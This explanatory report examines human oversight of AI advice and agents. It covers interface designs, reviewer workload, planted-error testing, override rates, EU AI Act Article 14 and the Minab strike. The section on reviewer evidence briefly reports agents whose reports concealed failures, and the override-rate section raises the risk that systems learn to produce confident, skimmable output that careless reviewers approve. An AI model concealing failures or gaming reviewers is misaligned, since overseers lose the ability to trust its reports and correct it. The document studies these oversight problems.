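RegulAR's graph could make such errors easier to catch, because it shows the wearer which actions the system has recorded as complete. If the milk is in the bowl and the graph shows that step as unfinished, the wearer can see that the system is wrong. This check takes little effort, like following the coloured line through the maze. However, two participants found the graph distracting, and the study did not test whether people used it to reject false warnings.

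### How the designs compare

| Design | Effect | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice | Less wrong advice accepted (64% to 48%), but no gain in overall accuracy | Some right advice lost, more complex to use, up to 30 seconds' wait | Moderate: 199 people, one task |
| Writing a reason for each decision | Fewer flawed suggestions accepted (65% to 41%), no detectable loss of sound ones | About 22 seconds per suggestion | Moderate: 129 students, half of the suggestions flawed |
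| Answering questions about the AI's plan | No clear benefit over having no questions | An extra step | Weak: analyses disagree |
| Explanation that argues for the AI's answer | Helps when the AI is right, harms on two of three tasks when it is wrong | More to read, and wrong advice more convincing | Fairly strong: three tasks, about 100 people per group |
| Explanation that exposes errors | Less wrong advice accepted on hard tasks | Works only if wrong answers come with visible faults | Moderate: large experiments, but only with mazes |
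| Confidence display | Directs checking to riskier advice, with an unclear effect on over-reliance | Confident errors get less attention | Weak: few direct comparisons |
| Guiding questions from a chatbot | Associated with better unaided judgement afterwards | Slower, and possibly less accurate at the time | Weak: correlations among 67 people |
| AR warnings based on a task graph | More of the wearer's errors detected, with fewer false alarms | Late warnings, distraction and possible dependence | Weak: 12 people, effect on checking the AI untested |

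## Working practices and legal rules for human oversight

An interface can make checking easier, but a mechanic also needs enough time for each job, the training to recognise a wrong part and permission to stop work. These depend on the employer and sometimes on the law.

### When a person's approval changes the outcome

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. Having someone sign off on each decision isn't enough. The person must also know when to step in and be able to do so. When people have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm, they have only an illusion of control. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight".

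A person who approves an AI's decisions can prevent a mistake only if they have time to check, information that doesn't come from the AI, the competence to recognise the mistake and the authority to refuse. Mistakes also have to be common enough for the person to stay alert for them. The person can be formally in charge even when any of these conditions is missing.

A reviewer who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can still reject decisions but will rarely know which ones to reject. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar problem among people who supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The agents keep asking for permission to continue, and people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

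More time doesn't help a reviewer who sees only what the AI provides. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and other work in which agents' reports concealed failures. A reviewer could read such a report carefully and still approve it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* therefore recommends giving reviewers the primary evidence, as well as a minimum amount of time for safety-critical decisions.

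Reviewers can lose competence over years, as the Finnish accountants may have done, or lack it from the start. An experienced programmer who has an agent write code in an unfamiliar language may have the right job title to review it but not the knowledge. An employer's targets can also discourage reviewers from using their formal authority. If managers judge reviewers by how many cases they complete, every refusal counts against the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping such targets and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from approval.

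The need for frequent errors conflicts with employers' wish to make errors rare. People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a simulated baggage search in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1 per cent of bags contained a target as when 50 per cent did. Trained radiologists and airport staff show the effect too.

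A reviewer corrects an AI error only when all five of these conditions hold. If each holds for 80 per cent of errors, independently of the others, the reviewer corrects about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). Fixing one condition completely raises this to 41 per cent, so an employer who adds only training or only time may see less improvement than expected.

### Artificial threats at airport checkpoints

Real threats are rare, so airports add artificial ones. In threat image projection, software inserts an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the security officer screening the bag presses a button to report a prohibited item, the system immediately shows whether it was artificial. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without it. Airports typically do this with 1 to 4 per cent of bags. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

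Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. The reliability of a score runs from 0, when differences between people's scores are pure chance, to 1, when they entirely reflect differences in skill. Lengthening a test raises its reliability:

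R₂ = k × R₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

Here R₁ is the reliability of the original test and R₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. In the first six months, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for an individual, required 159 images. By the last six months, screeners were finding more of the images and so differed less from one another, which raised the number required for 0.8 to 324. More than four in five screeners had seen fewer than 324 images.

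The scores also predicted how well screeners did in about 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the artificial images had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item, which would raise a 79 per cent chance to about 85 per cent.

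Artificial threats are therefore a reasonable way to measure how well screeners detect threats. The airport data can't show whether using them also improves detection, because no group of screeners worked without them. Scores rose over the four years, but familiarity with the images could explain that. Using them may even cause a new mistake, because a screener who reports an item and learns that it isn't artificial may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. This is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep running covert tests.

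Laboratory experiments provide some evidence on whether frequent targets keep people alert. Chen and Howe describe one in which people searched 1,000 X-ray images, 2 per cent of which contained a target. The researchers added ten bursts of 40 images, half of them with a target, and told people whether they had answered correctly. With the bursts, people missed no more of the rare targets than of the frequent ones. However, they also raised more false alarms, because they had become more willing to report a target without getting better at recognising one.

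Researchers separate these two changes with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Someone who finds 80 per cent of targets and raises false alarms on 20 per cent of the other images has a d′ of about 1.7. So does someone who finds 90 per cent and raises false alarms on 34 per cent. The second person is more useful at a checkpoint, where a false alarm means a bag search, than in a job where stopping is expensive.

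Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later experiment in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags, only the fourth of which contained many weapons. The screeners became better at detecting threats in that set and remained so in the fifth, when threats were rare again, although practice on the earlier sets may have helped. The benefit may not last long, since Chen and Howe cite research in which it wore off within a few dozen images.

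Chen and Howe tested whether inserted targets could replace a second reader in breast screening. Volunteers looked for a letter T in noisy images, 4 per cent of which contained one. Either two people read every image, or one person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images that all contained a T, which raised the overall share with a target to 44 per cent. With the extra images, people searched for 22.8 seconds before deciding that nothing was there, up from 13.5 seconds. They seemed to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms, with no clear gain in sensitivity. A second experiment with tumour-like blobs gave a similar result. Inserted targets changed how people searched but did not clearly beat a second reader, and Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

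In these experiments, inserted targets raised the share of images with a target to close to half, at least for a time. The 1 to 4 per cent that airports use may be enough to measure vigilance but too little to maintain it. The inserted items also have to resemble the real ones. In another experiment Chen and Howe cite, showing people a water bottle in 44 per cent of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1 per cent.

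An employer could test mechanics in the same way by planting wrong arrows. The errors would have to be plausible, because spotting an arrow that points to empty air would be poor preparation for spotting one that points to the neighbouring bolt. The system would also have to cancel each error before the mechanic damaged anything. A mechanic who saw 50 arrows a day would meet 100 planted errors in about 14 working weeks at a planting rate of 2.9 per cent, the rate at Buser's airport. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar tests for people who supervise AI agents, with a break, a change of task or retraining for those who miss the errors. They have not measured the effect of this approach.

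### Scheduled work without the aid

Besides testing people with planted errors while the aid is on, organisations can have them work regularly without it, which is meant to preserve the skill they need to notice its mistakes. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encourages but does not require airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that people regularly do their underlying task without AI, and again report no measured benefit.

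The closest evidence on scheduling regular work without AI comes from two colonoscopy studies, one in Poland and one in Japan, in which doctors continued to do some examinations without it. Their results conflict, and neither study compared different schedules, so employers have little basis for choosing between one day in ten without AI and one in two.

If the software helps as much as it did in the veterans' hospitals, a doctor who switches it off for one patient in ten will miss an adenoma in about one extra patient in every 200. Practising on a simulator or on recorded examinations instead would avoid these misses, but it takes up working time.

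### What override rates reveal

Mitchell and colleagues recommend tracking how often reviewers reject an AI's output (the override rate), how long they take and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, reviewers may be paying less attention. The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. For example, two hypothetical reviewers might each see 1,000 pieces of advice, 100 of them wrong.

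| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 9.5% |
| Reviewer B | 5 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 9.5% |

If two reviewers override the AI equally often, a manager who saw only the override rate would think they were equally careful, even if one catches ten times as many errors as the other. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers may have stopped checking or the AI may have improved. Managers could tell the two reviewers apart by planting errors or by having a random sample of their decisions checked again.

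Turning the rejection rate into a target would make it less informative, because a reviewer who has to reject 5 per cent of cases could choose them at random. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They also warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. They propose monitoring but did not test whether it reduces harm.

Mitchell and colleagues raise another possible risk of careless approvals. Developers often train and evaluate AI on how users respond to it, so if tired reviewers approve whatever output is confident and easy to skim, the system may learn to produce more of it. This risk is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues have not yet observed it.

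### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in areas such as employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

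Knowing that a system's cues may be wrong only weakly protects people from following them. Warden and colleagues told students that the cues in their headsets might be wrong, and most still followed the wrong arrows. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that overseers must catch. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act therefore covers several of the conditions for effective oversight but doesn't specify how to show that they are met.

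Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. How much a second person helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If each accepts 30 per cent of false matches, only 9 per cent will get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 30 per cent will when they make the same mistakes. Chen and Howe cite evidence from visual search that when one person misses a target, the other tends to miss it too.

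None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028. A surgical headset could fall into the second group, but a headset that shows a mechanic which bolt to loosen may not count as high-risk, because the classification depends on what the AI is for.

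### Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies and argues that they assume abilities people lack. People often miss an algorithm's mistakes, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse. The students in Warden and colleagues' study likewise lost more by rejecting correct arrows than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

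Green also argues that these policies can do harm. A government may adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will review its decisions, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises his later point that overseers review many cases on a tight schedule. Overseers are answerable for the decisions, although the agency sets the schedule and the vendor builds the software.

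Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the rules still assign responsibility and give someone the power to stop the system. Stopping a system can require much less skill than checking each of its outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone tracks performance over many cases. A hospital that discovers its software missed 20 brain haemorrhages in a month can switch it off, even if no radiologist could have caught every miss at the time.

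This is a good reason to have a stop button, provided somebody counts the misses and can accept the delays caused by switching the system off, but it is a poor reason to hold the radiologist responsible for the misses. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends naming one person responsible for the safety of the whole system and deciding in advance what level of failure will lead to its withdrawal. That would place responsibility with someone who has more control over the outcome than the radiologist does.

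Green would rather regulate institutions than rely on individual overseers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review the case. Such evidence is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a field consisting largely of conceptual work and controlled studies that use artificial checking tasks. An agency could meet Green's requirement by citing an experiment on students that has little relevance to its own staff. Testing its own reviewers with known errors before launch would provide more convincing evidence.

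### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Journalists reported that at least 123 children died, and a UN mission reported 157 deaths in total. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets.

Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. They said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline therefore overstates what the article reports. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*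 (2026). Other press accounts citing US officials mention ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

The official findings could help to settle the dispute, but the Pentagon has not published them. Its investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress demanded their release in July. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the findings were still unreleased on 26 November. For now, public explanations of the causes rely on unnamed officials' accounts of the unpublished document.

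David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, the approval may not have been a real check. Newsweek reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. But many teams can work at once, and planning may have started well before the war, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent on the school.

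The factors in the press reports would also call for different remedies. If reviewers had only old records and images, they needed newer information, because more time with the same material might have led them to the same decision. If someone gave a warning and nobody acted on it, the problem was authority or communication. If reviewers accepted Maven's recommendation without looking at newer information that was available, that would be automation bias. Distinguishing these cases would require the Pentagon to disclose what the reviewers saw, how long they had and whether anyone tried to stop the strike.
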